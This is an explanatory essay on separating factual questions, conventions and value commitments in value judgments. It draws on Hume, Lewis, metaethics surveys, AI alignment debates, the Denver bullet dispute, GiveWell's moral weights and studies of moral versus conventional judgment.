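# Separating factual questions from conventional choices in human value judgments

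## What counts as a fact, a convention or a value commitment

A value judgment is a judgment that something is better, worse, right, wrong or to be done, such as "this policy is better than that one" or "the AI assistant should refuse". Most value judgments combine several questions, though people tend to accept or reject them whole. Evidence or logic can answer some of these questions. Others are matters of commitment, which people continue to dispute with reasons, and others are matters of convention, which only need settling one way or another. Philosophers have argued about how to separate these kinds of question since at least the eighteenth century, and people who decide how AI systems should behave now face the same problem.

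Suppose a town council is choosing between speed limits of 30 and 40 miles per hour for its main road. In this invented example, the lower limit would prevent one death every ten years and add a total of 50,000 hours a year to drivers' travel time. If deaths and delay are all that matter, the better limit depends on a weight, a number for how much one outcome counts against another. Here the weight is how many hours of travel one life counts for. If the lower limit prevents D deaths and adds T hours of travel a year, and a life has a weight of w hours, the lower limit is better when w × D > T, or w > T/D. With these figures T/D is 500,000 hours, or about 57 years. The council should choose 30 if it gives a life a weight greater than that, and 40 if the weight is smaller.

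The questions about deaths and hours are factual subquestions. A factual subquestion is a part of a value judgment whose answer, once people have defined its terms, depends only on logic or on how the world is, including human psychology. Such a question is determinable, meaning that some possible evidence or proof would settle it, whether or not anyone has it yet. D is a factual matter even if the town never runs the trial that would determine it. How much residents dislike delay is also a factual question, since it concerns their psychology, but how much their dislike ought to count is a different question.

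The weight w is a value commitment, which means that people hold it for reasons and dispute it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also a fact.

The speed limit sign could show a round number in miles or in kilometres, and nothing about crashes or the worth of a life favours either unit. The choice of unit is conventional because it has several workable answers, people must settle on one and keep to it, and nothing independent of their decision singles out that answer. How well people sort real questions into fact, convention and value commitment is a separate empirical question. Who should settle the questions that evidence leaves open is also partly empirical.

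### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The council cannot deduce a limit from the crash figures alone. The usual reason goes back to David Hume, who remarked in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining the step. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), reads this as a point about logic. The conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was missing from the premises, so a conclusion about what anyone ought to do needs a premise about what someone ought to do.

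The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that the principle is not strictly correct. From "the road is wet" it follows that either the road is wet or the council ought to lower the speed limit, so a conclusion containing "ought" follows from a premise without one. But any other clause could replace the "ought" clause and the argument would still be valid. Pigden therefore limits the principle to conclusions where the "ought" can't be replaced in this way, and in that form it holds.

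It is also narrower than people often think. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by logic alone either, and becomes valid only with the definition of "bachelor". If a definition tied "ought" to natural facts in the same way, the council could derive a limit from its figures. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought no such definition was possible. Hume did not share that view. Pigden points out that Hume defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and treated which qualities do so as a question of plain fact.

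So the gap shows that an argument for 30 contains a premise about value, perhaps in the form of a definition, and that someone ought to find and state it. It does not show that the premise is not a fact. Many philosophers have taken the gap as support for non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are not true or false but instead express emotions or convey commands. Pigden seems right that the rule about premises and conclusions explains the gap without a theory of moral language. By logic alone, premises that never mention kilometres also yield nothing substantial about kilometres, but this does not show that claims about kilometres cannot be true or false.

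### Lewis on convention

For conventional choices the standard account is the one that the philosopher David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations in which each person's best action depends on what the others do and all of them want their actions to fit together. The side of the road is the familiar case. It matters little to a driver whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, and it matters a great deal that they all do the same. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a paper on conventions that a single person can keep, gives the simplest payoffs for such a game, 1 to each player if the choices match and 0 if they fail to:

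| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lewis calls a combination of actions an equilibrium when each person has done as well as possible given what the others did. Both-left and both-right are equilibria here. If both drivers keep right, each gets 1 and would get 0 by switching alone, so neither has a reason to switch.

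A convention is a self-sustaining regularity of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces Lewis's definition, in which everyone conforms to the regularity in a recurring situation, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone also prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must also be an incompatible regularity that everyone would have preferred everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A convention doesn't require an agreement. This was important to Lewis, whose main interest was language, because the first agreement about how to use words would already have needed words.

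The clause about a rival regularity makes conventions arbitrary, but the alternatives need not be equally good. In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet at any of three places, and meeting is worth 1.5, 1.2 or 1 to each of them, depending on the place. All three meetings are equilibria, since anyone who goes elsewhere alone gets at most 0.5. A population can therefore keep the worst of its workable arrangements for a long time. Whether a different arrangement would serve its members better, given what they want, is a factual subquestion, even though each of them does best today by following the current one.

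A convention can also leave some people worse off than an alternative would. Suppose two diners want to eat together but favour different restaurants, so each meal together is worth 2 to one of them and 1 to the other. Both prefer either restaurant to eating alone, but they could reasonably argue about which to choose. A coin toss that both obey gives each an expected 1.5. Their choice therefore involves a question of fairness, which is a value commitment, as well as a need to coordinate.

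Several of Lewis's critics conclude that conventionality comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, who argue that arbitrariness depends on factors such as how likely a solution is to emerge and last, and Cailin O'Connor, who expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. The town's sign is a small example, because the choice of unit is almost, but not entirely, independent of the factual question. A limit of 30 miles per hour is about 48 kilometres per hour, so a council that rounds it to 50 raises the limit by roughly one mile per hour, which may slightly affect crashes.

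Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a point of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, although none of them knows of an alternative. If he is right, people can defend a conventional choice as seriously as a value commitment and see no difference between the two.

The term "conventional choice" is also broader than Lewis's definition. A clerk who decides always to round halves upward, just to keep their own work consistent, has made a conventional choice without coordinating with anyone else.

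### Where the metaethical positions draw the line

Metaethics studies whether value claims can be true and, if so, what makes them true. Its main positions are all compatible with D and T being factual, but they differ on w. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Of those who answered the question on moral realism, 62% accepted or leaned toward it, against 26% for anti-realism. A more detailed question, with 1,024 answers, let respondents choose more than one position, and 18% gave some other answer, so the shares below do not add up to 100%.

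Realists hold that some value claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They think w can have a correct value, and that a council using another is mistaken, much as it could be mistaken about D. Naturalist realists, 32% in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, think these truths consist in natural facts, for instance about human flourishing, so research might be able to find w. Non-naturalists, 27%, think facts about value are not natural facts, so a count of crashes or a poll of residents would never by itself amount to finding a fact about value.

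Even if w is correct, the council might still have something to decide. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises this problem for Timothy Williamson's recent defence of realism. Someone who knows the normative facts can still wonder whether to consult them, so knowing them may not settle what to do. On Clarke-Doane's account, the only people who avoid this problem are non-cognitivists who treat "what ought I to do?" as the question of what to do, because settling that question results in an intention.

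Expressivists (11%) are non-cognitivists in this broad family. They think the weight someone puts on a life expresses an attitude, and that two councillors with different weights can disagree permanently without either making a factual error. Error theorists (5%) think that moral claims are attempts to state facts, but that there are no such facts.

Constructivists, at 21%, say that the right weight is whatever a suitable procedure would produce, such as agreement among people reasoning under fair conditions. What a given procedure would produce is a factual subquestion, though possibly a very hard one. But much of the value commitment lies in choosing which procedure counts as suitable.

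Conventionalists hold that moral truths result from social agreement, mostly tacit. The survey did not offer this view as an option. In Gilbert Harman's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, moral statements are true only relative to a society's conventions, so infanticide may be horrific by one society's standard and routine by another's. Not everything that rests on convention is relative in this way. For example, it is simply a fact that a certain person owns a certain house, even though property conventions make it so. Similarly, the town's choice of which unit to post is conventional, but anyone can check which unit the signs now use.

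### Societies without shared values

A recent view close to conventionalism comes from AI research. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with a single correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which a geometer can adopt or replace with another to get a different but consistent geometry. They treat disagreement as permanent and argue that conventions, norms and institutions such as courts and traffic laws hold societies together. These can work even among people who dislike them, through perceived legitimacy, self-interest, coercion or inertia.

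On this view, an AI system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting, and developers should not try to align it with one set of human values, because no such set exists. The post's evidence consists of examples of rival ideas of fairness, Christian and Buddhist teachings about the soul, and disagreements that persist despite education and time to think. These examples make permanent disagreement plausible for some questions, but do not show how many.

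Leibo and colleagues also play down the line between fact and opinion, which bears directly on the three-way sort. They argue that members of a culture cannot reliably tell a rule that cooperation depends on from a "silly" one, because breaking either brings the same punishment. Burge's islanders are in a similar position. This is a good reason to distrust quick sorting, including one's own, but a weaker reason to think there is nothing to sort. Whether cooperation would suffer without a given rule is a factual subquestion, and calling some rules silly assumes that it has an answer. The post itself distinguishes disagreements that better information and argument might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.

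One reader of the post objected that nobody needs convergence and that people's values can differ freely. The reader argued that coherent extrapolated volition applies only where human values already cohere. This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. The reply was that whoever measures this coherence does so from inside one culture, so people elsewhere couldn't distinguish the result from an imposition. That is a serious worry about any practical version of the proposal, but it doesn't refute the idea itself, as the respondent partly conceded.

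Another reader could not reconcile the quilt with the conviction that some practices are atrocities and should be opposed even where a community considers them essential to its culture. The post does allow for condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, but it bases this on principles that liberal democracies defend on practical grounds, which is less than this reader wanted. A third reader thought that some overall goal, such as outcomes people would be happier with in hindsight, could help in judging whether the mechanisms for managing conflict work. The reply was that people cannot coordinate around a goal they will know only afterwards. That seems to miss part of the point, because the reader had suggested the goal as a way to compare outcomes at similar levels of coordination.

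### Using the sort without settling metaethics

A council can distinguish facts, conventions and value commitments without deciding which of these philosophers is right. "Value commitment" describes a question that people treat as open to reasons and dispute. A realist and an expressivist can both apply that description to w, and they can agree on T/D and on what follows from any particular w. Some results do depend on metaethics, and an honest analysis has to say so where they arise. The clearest example is the claim that somebody's weight is mistaken even though they have all the relevant facts and reason consistently. Most realists can make sense of that claim, but a simple expressivist has trouble doing so.

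This dependence can lead designers of AI systems into serious mistakes. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Wei Dai, who worked in cryptography and writes about AI safety, warns against building consequential systems on one's own metaethical theory. As an intern with no experience in the area, Dai quickly broke a random number generator that a confident colleague had designed for a product. Cryptographers learn from such episodes not to deploy home-made schemes. Philosophers' theories are rarely refuted so clearly, which makes overconfidence harder to correct.

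In the discussion, Dai warns that if moral realism is true, aligning an AI with human values is the wrong goal, and the system should instead work out moral truths and follow them. If realism is false, that design could be disastrous. A designer who assumes non-cognitivism may see no need for an AI to help people reflect on their values, which would also be disastrous if people can be wrong about their values.

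In an earlier post, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Dai takes seriously a range of possibilities, from facts about value that most intelligent beings would discover and share to there being no normative facts at all, even about rationality. In between is the possibility that a person's reflection on what to want has no stable end point and could depend on whether the person drank a cup of coffee before starting. A town that set w by asking what residents would think after reflection would then get different answers from the same resident.

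Some commenters doubted the analogy because cryptography has well-tested libraries to fall back on, while metaethics has no theory that everyone accepts. Dai granted this and based the comparison on how easily people in both fields become overconfident. Dai also answered the complaint that researchers must be free to invent, saying that the warning applies to deployment and not to proposing new ideas. One commenter proposed relying on science, particularly evolutionary moral psychology, instead of philosophy, but identified the underlying position as naturalism, which is one of the contested theories.

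Dai's first suggestion is to look for designs that do not depend on controversial philosophy, and to explain why a design would turn out well, or at least acceptably, under each currently held position. An AI system that estimates D and T for a council nearly meets that standard, because its estimates are right or wrong under all of these positions. The designers of a system that also supplies w have to explain what happens if their view of w is false.

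## Breaking a value judgment into separate questions

The town council's choice was easy to take apart because it had two options and two outcomes, so the single ratio T/D showed which weights favoured which speed limit. Most decisions have more of both. Decision analysts, who study how people can structure hard choices, use a longer procedure that asks each question separately and then puts the answers together:

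1. State the options, including doing nothing.
2. List the outcomes that matter.
3. Estimate how much of each outcome each option would produce.
4. Give each outcome a weight.
5. Combine the estimates and weights into a total for each option.
6. Change the inputs, one at a time and then together, to see which changes alter the ranking.

In *Risk*, a guide to public controversies over hazardous technologies, Fischhoff describes much the same sequence for officials comparing policies. Estimating outcomes means answering factual subquestions, and the weights are value commitments. The other steps mix facts and values, so it matters how people carry them out.

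The list of options limits the rest of the analysis. If the town never considers speed cameras, it can't rank them first, whatever estimates and weights it uses. Analysts also need to work out what inaction would lead to, because a policy's effects are good or bad only in comparison with what would happen otherwise.

Choosing which outcomes to count involves many value judgments, even before anyone assigns weights. Fischhoff cites a comparison by Crouch and Wilson, who found that coal mines in the early 1980s were much safer than those of 30 years earlier when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by deaths per employee. The two measures differed because each miner was producing more coal. Both figures are correct, and Crouch and Wilson suggest that a government needing a certain amount of coal would look at the first, while a union leader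 might look at the second. Similarly, counting deaths treats all deaths alike, while counting lost years of life gives more weight to deaths among the young.

Experts usually supply the estimates, and the people affected, or their representatives, supply the weights. A crash researcher is a better judge of what a speed limit will do, but has no better claim than anyone else to decide how many hours of travel a life is worth. However, experts also tend to choose the units and definitions, as the coal figures show, and they make educated guesses where data are missing. Whoever supplies the weights should therefore be able to see and challenge those choices.

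The usual way to combine the answers is a weighted sum. If an option produces amounts x₁, x₂ and so on of the listed outcomes, and their weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, its total is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Adding scores makes sense when the value of one outcome does not depend on how much there is of another. Multiplying makes sense when one factor is useless without the other. For example, a medicine does nothing if it never arrives, so we should multiply its benefit by the chance that it arrives. The choice of rule can change the ranking. Suppose one school scores 9 for teaching and 1 for safety, and another scores 4 for each. Adding favours the first school by 10 to 8, while multiplying favours the second by 16 to 9. Adding would be the wrong rule for a parent who thinks excellent teaching cannot make up for danger, because it lets a high teaching score offset a low safety score.

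People's unaided judgments often resemble weighted sums. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a 1954 study in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. A weighted sum fitted to each clinician's estimates for half the patients predicted that clinician's estimates for the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. This does not show that adding is the right rule for a policy. But the clinicians could not accurately state their weights, which is a reason to write weights down instead of relying on an overall impression.

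### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1976, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman published one of the best-known applications of this approach to a public dispute. Two years earlier, the Denver police had decided to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets because they thought the bullets too often failed to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming it flattened on impact and would therefore stop people more effectively, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. Public hearings followed, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

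Hammond and Adelman thought the argument had gone wrong because everyone was debating which bullet was better. That question combined what a bullet should accomplish with what particular bullets do. Policy makers were judging ballistics without the training to do so, and ballistics experts were making policy judgments poorly.

According to Dhami and Mumpower, the researchers first asked the policy makers which effects of a bullet mattered to them. They arrived at three: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings, weighting the three effects equally, and identified a bullet that had greater stopping effectiveness than the standard one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted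 it, and the police began using it.

Equal weights are a value commitment, though they may look neutral between people who care most about officers' safety and people who care most about injuries. A resident could reasonably have wanted harm to bystanders to count double.

In this case, though, the weights mattered less than the dispute suggested. The recommended bullet beat the standard one on all three effects, so any set of positive weights would have favoured it. Analysts call this dominance, and it is worth checking for before arguing about weights. The weights could affect only the choice between the recommended bullet and other possible replacements. Even there, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so shifting weight from one to the other would hardly have changed the result.

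This also limits what we can conclude from the case. If every bullet that was better at stopping people had also injured them more, as the opponents expected, the city would have had to choose between stopping people more effectively and injuring them less. Separating the questions would have revealed that conflict but not resolved it.

Adelman later generalized from this and similar work that policy makers should be responsible for judgments about what ought to be, technical experts should be responsible for judgments about what is or will be, and an explicit calculation should combine them. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that failing to separate the two kinds of judgment wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

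The Denver experts' ratings may not have been purely factual, since somebody had to decide which injuries are "serious". Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, reply to this kind of objection that facts and values need not be completely separated. They say it is enough to remove blatantly evaluative statements, and that values shared by all the contending groups can stay mixed in with the facts. That reply works for Denver if both sides would have called the same wounds serious. Otherwise, the definition needed settling before the experts rated anything.

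### GiveWell's arithmetic

Ratings like Denver's have no natural unit, so it is hard to see what a given weight implies. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) uses more concrete quantities, defining 1 unit as the value of doubling one person's consumption, roughly what the person can buy and use, for one year. Preventing a death is worth 127 units for a child aged one to four, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability is worth 2.3 units.

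The unit is a conventional choice. GiveWell could set the value of a one-year-old's life at 1 and a year of doubled consumption at 1/127, and every ranking would stay the same. The ratio between them is a value commitment, and GiveWell says there is no one correct approach to it.

GiveWell multiplies within each kind of benefit and then adds across kinds. In one of its simplified examples, a programme corrects 100 cases of clubfoot, and the benefit lasts 50 years. Clubfoot has a severity of 0.237 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), so the total benefit is 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units. In another example, a malaria programme averts 100 deaths at an average age of one, for a total benefit of 100 × 127 = 12,700 units.

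Suppose a donor could instead fund a cash programme, at the same cost, worth 8,000 units. This figure is invented to make the comparison fairly close. The malaria programme is worth more, but either of two changes would reverse the ranking. In early 2019 GiveWell used a weight of 48 for averting a child's death, based on the views of its staff. At that weight the malaria programme is worth only 4,800 units, although the facts are the same. If the weight stays at 127 but the programme averts only 60 deaths, it is worth 7,620 units, which is also less than the cash programme.

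| Value of the malaria programme, in units | Weight of 48 per death | Weight of 127 per death |
|---|---|---|
| Averts 60 deaths | 2,880 | 7,620 |
| Averts 100 deaths | 4,800 | 12,700 |

Only the bottom right figure exceeds 8,000. With 100 deaths averted, the programmes tie at a weight of 8,000/100 = 80. With a weight of 127, they tie at 8,000/127, or about 63 deaths averted. Either input would have to fall by 37% to produce a tie, because the total is the number of deaths averted multiplied by the weight. Which input deserves more attention therefore depends on how far each could plausibly move, and the weight for a child has already more than doubled since early 2019.

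Changing one input at a time can also make a ranking look safer than it is. If the programme averts 80 deaths, it still ranks higher, with 10,160 units. If the weight is 100, the figure GiveWell adopted for a child after a survey in 2019, it still ranks higher, with 10,000. With both changes, its total falls to 8,000 and it ties with the alternative.

The number of deaths averted depends in turn on how many children die of malaria in the area, how much the medicine reduces that number and how many of the children reached would otherwise have gone without it. If the true value of each is 15% lower than the estimate, the programme averts about 61 deaths instead of 100, which is few enough to put cash ahead.

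Real comparisons can be less sensitive to the choice of weights. GiveWell's 2025 post *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of around 15 very poor people for a year or prevent two children's deaths from malaria. At current weights, that is 15 units against about 254. Even the old staff weight gives 96 units for the two children, and cash would be worth more only if the weight per death fell below 7.5. These figures leave out cash's effects on health and on people who do not receive it, so the gap is probably smaller. Still, a donor could disagree with GiveWell about the weight by a factor of ten and reach the same decision.

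GiveWell has revised both its weights and its factual estimates. It calculated that its 2020 weights made three of its recommended health charities look 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash. In 2024, it raised its estimate of what cash transfers achieve. GiveDirectly (2024) reported that this had not changed GiveWell's top charities or funding recommendations, though it might in the future.

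Programmes closer to GiveWell's funding threshold are more sensitive to the weights. GiveWell expects that doubling the weight on consumption would lift some income-raising programmes above the threshold, leading it to fund more of them and fewer life-saving programmes. Readers can run such tests by copying GiveWell's workbook and entering their own weights.

These weights come from GiveWell's page, last updated in July 2025. GiveWell describes them as unsatisfactory and unfinished, and paid the research organisation IDinsight to try new ways of asking people about such trade-offs. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, IDinsight's final report on that work, defends using explicit numbers on the grounds that anyone dividing limited money between programmes already makes these trade-offs, whether or not they write them down.

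### Errors and how to notice them

A physician who commented on GiveWell's post thought that the weight for a child's death left out the parents' grief, which can last for many years. A GiveWell employee replied that the weights rest largely on preferences people state in surveys, and that parents who responded might already have considered grief. Some respondents in the 2019 survey did mention it. Adding a separate entry for grief could therefore count it twice, but omitting the entry could leave grief out for respondents who had not thought of it. One sign of double counting is that people give the same reason for two entries on the list. A useful test is whether the second entry would still matter if the first were held fixed.

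It can be right to count two outcomes separately even when they tend to occur together. In Denver, the bullets likely to cause serious injury were also the ones likely to harm bystanders, but it was right to count both because a wounded suspect and a wounded bystander are separate harms.

Leaving an outcome off the list is probably the more common mistake. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite Nutt's finding that firms often judge their strategies by too few criteria and make better decisions when they consider more. GiveWell acknowledges that its three main outcomes omit some benefits. Better access to contraception may give women more autonomy and less anxiety, and surgery to repair a fistula may reduce stigma. Fischhoff adds worry to the list of things analysts overlook, since people near a hazardous plant may live with stress for years even if no accident happens. Whether worry should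 count when it is out of proportion to the danger is a further question of value.

If someone accepts every estimate and every weight but still prefers the option with the lower total, that is a sign that an outcome is missing from the analysis. It is better to ask what they are thinking of before calling them irrational. Tracing consequences systematically also helps find missing outcomes. When Harriss and Hohenemser accounted for all the mercury released into the environment, they concluded that pollution controls had replaced a few big polluters with many smaller ones without reducing total releases.

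Weights can also be meaningless because the people who gave them did not know the range of outcomes. Suppose the town council asks residents how safety compares with travel time, and they say safety is twice as important. An analyst scores each speed limit on both, from 0 for the worst available result to 1 for the best. The lower limit gets 1 for safety and 0 for time, and the higher limit gets the reverse, so the lower limit wins by 2 to 1. It would win by the same margin if it prevented one death every thousand years instead of one every ten, because the scores would still run from 0 to 1. With the original figures, the residents' answer implies that a life is worth a million hours of travel. If the lower limit prevented only one death every thousand years, the same answer would imply 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years.

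People do make this mistake. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on ways of asking for weights. When participants rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range of outcomes, although a wider range should have meant a larger weight. An analyst can check for this by changing the range and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the respondents were probably rating safety in general. It is safer to ask for an exchange between stated amounts. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, similarly describes a trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. GiveWell's 127 has this form, whereas the meaning of Denver's equal weights depends on what the ends of the experts' rating scales stood for.

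Breaking a judgment into separate questions can produce a total that no party accepts. Suppose two advisers both prefer the cash programme, worth 8,000 units, to the malaria programme. One expects the malaria programme to avert 160 deaths and uses a weight of 48 units per death averted, which gives 7,680. The other expects it to avert 60 deaths and uses a weight of 127, which gives 7,620. A mediator who averages their estimates and their weights separately gets 110 × 87.5 = 9,625 and recommends the malaria programme, which neither adviser prefers.

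The advisers agreed on cash only because their differences about facts and about weights happened to cancel out. If evidence later shows that 110 deaths is the right estimate, the second adviser should switch to the malaria programme, which would be worth 13,970 units at that adviser's weight. The first should stay with cash, because the programme would be worth only 5,280 units at a weight of 48. The mediator should therefore settle the number of deaths before seeking a compromise on the weights.

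If the parties share the same estimates and all still reject the total, the list or the rule for combining its items may be wrong. Fischhoff notes that cost-benefit analysts seldom remind readers that their analyses cover only total costs and benefits, not who pays and who gains. Residents might reject a speed limit that saves time overall if all the extra crashes would happen outside one school. The council would then need to add the distribution of harm to its list. The total may also be right and the residents' first reaction wrong. The arithmetic does not settle that, but each objector can use it to find which number they would have to change, and by how much, to reach a different result.

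## Deciding which questions are factual, and how well people do it

In Denver, ballistics experts could rate the bullets only after someone had decided which questions belonged to ballistics. Anyone who takes a value judgment apart has to make a decision like that about every part. Three questions help:

1. What observation or proof would change the answer?
2. Would another answer serve as well if everyone adopted it?
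3. Do people have reasons for their answer that would survive that swap?

Part of a value judgment is a factual subquestion if some possible observation or proof would settle it. If no possible observation or proof would settle it, and another answer would serve as well, it is a conventional choice. If people would still have reasons for their own answer after everyone else had switched to the other one, it is a value commitment.

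Suppose a school's governors are revising its rules and ask whether spanking reduces disruption. This is a factual subquestion, because a comparison of similar schools could change the answer. If they also ask which side of the corridor pupils should walk on, that is a conventional choice, like which side of the road to drive on.

The question of whether teachers may spank pupils if it works is harder to classify. Many opponents would first cite evidence that spanking harms children. That evidence answers further factual subquestions, so the governors should set those aside and ask whether spanking would be acceptable if it reduced disruption by a given amount and harmed pupils by a given amount. Some would still say that no adult should hit a child, and because they would say so even if every school spanked pupils, their answer is a value commitment.

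The fourth example, a rule that pupils must not call teachers by their first names, remains unclear. One governor may think the rule is a convention, because surnames show respect only because people take them that way, and first names would do just as well in a school where everyone used them. Another may think such familiarity between a child and a teacher is wrong whatever the custom. Either might change their mind after visiting a school where pupils use first names and behave well, but may not know beforehand whether they would. The governors can record the rule as unclear and still decide whether to keep it.

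People easily make two mistakes with these questions. They may conclude that a question is not factual because nobody knows the answer. They may also confuse the rule the school has, which a visitor could check, with the rule it should have. Both mistakes probably affect the experiments on how people sort these questions.

### Moral rules and conventions

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried a version of the swap with children. In the moral/conventional task, which Elliott Turiel and his colleagues developed, an experimenter describes someone breaking a rule, for example by pulling another child's hair or talking out of turn in class. The experimenter then asks how bad the act was, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong elsewhere, and why.

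*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) reviews findings that children as young as three and a half, and adults of many nationalities and religions, usually said that hurting someone was serious and would be wrong anywhere, with or without a rule. They treated talking out of turn as less serious and as wrong only where a rule forbade it. *Representations of moral violations* gives the Turiel school's explanation, which is that hitting someone without provocation always causes harm, so neither authority nor consensus can make it acceptable.

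Some people treat harmless acts as moral violations, so the governors can't sort rules just by asking whether breaking them hurts anyone. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave mostly "moral" answers even about addressing a teacher by first name. American college students judged disgusting breaches of etiquette to be serious, and wrong even if an authority allowed them, but did not think they were wrong everywhere.

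Kelly and colleagues tested the other half of the account, that people treat harmful acts as wrong whatever the rules say. They suspected that earlier results depended on playground examples, which researchers had used even with imprisoned murderers. In their online survey, 1,635 adults, most of them in the United States, each read two versions of one scenario and said whether the act was OK. In six of the nine sets of scenarios, an authority forbade the act in only one version.

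| Act | OK when not forbidden | OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

The time and place of an act also affected participants' judgments. Many more participants accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor when it was set 300 years ago than when it was set in 2004. The difference was small for slavery, which 11% accepted when it was set in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% accepted when it was set in the American South.

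These results are weaker evidence against Turiel than they first appear. A teacher who spanks a pupil where the law forbids it also disobeys the law and the principal. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking itself can therefore condemn that teacher without thinking that rules decide whether harm is wrong. Trainees who join a unit where rough interrogations are official policy may also have agreed to them. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised the 2007 paper's argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*.

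The survey shows that harm is an unreliable shortcut for sorting factual questions from conventional choices. When a governor says that spanking is wrong, a useful question is whether spanking would still be wrong if the law allowed it.

### Whether people treat moral claims as objective

Other researchers have asked people directly whether moral claims are matters of fact or opinion. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or an opinion. They then picked five statements that each student felt strongly about and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, or that perhaps neither of them was mistaken.

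The researchers combined the two answers into a score. A student scored 3 for calling a statement true or false and saying the other person was mistaken, and 1 for calling it an opinion and saying nobody need be mistaken. In a second experiment, with 76 students, the researchers changed the first question to whether there could be a correct answer.

| Kind of statement | "True", first experiment | "Can have a correct answer", second experiment | Average score, first and second experiments |
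|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 84% | 89% | 2.91, 2.70 |
| Ethics | 37% | 53% | 2.56, 2.60 |
| Convention | 55% | 64% | 2.00, 1.97 |
| Taste | 7% | 17% | 1.34, 1.43 |

Ethical statements scored close to factual ones and well above conventional ones, which is the paper's main finding. But students were more willing to call conventional statements true than to call ethical ones true. In the first experiment, 86% said a statement about driving on the left was true, but only 61% said it was true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is morally bad.

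This is less odd than it seems, because the instructions told students to assume that events took place in the United States, where driving on the left is against the rules. Students could correctly call the statement true and still accept that another country might have a different rule. "Is this true?" is therefore a poor question for identifying conventions, since a convention in force makes many statements true.

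The students' answers about ethics also varied with the issue. They leaned towards accepting abortion and stem cell research, but only 2% called either statement true. Only 13 of the 50 put all their ethical statements in the same category. Later work by Goodwin and Darley suggests that perceived consensus is one reason, since people gave more objectivist answers when they thought more of society agreed. Consensus is a bad rule for sorting factual questions from value commitments, because a bitter dispute can depend on a factual subquestion and everyone can share a value commitment.

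In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) thought earlier studies had exaggerated how objectivist people are. When two people from the same culture disagree about a moral question, a cultural relativist can also say that one of them is wrong, because that person departs from the culture's dominant view. Pölzler and Wright therefore asked a follow-up question about people from different cultures. They also explained the philosophical distinctions, checked that participants understood them, and included answer options for several kinds of anti-realism.

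They analysed responses from 117 people, after excluding 55 others for reasons such as rushing or failing checks. No one was consistently realist, which required realist answers in all the general tasks and in at least 90% of the tasks about particular statements. Half were consistently anti-realist. Only 2% of answers about racial discrimination were realist, whereas 79% of Goodwin and Darley's second group had said a similar question could have a correct answer.

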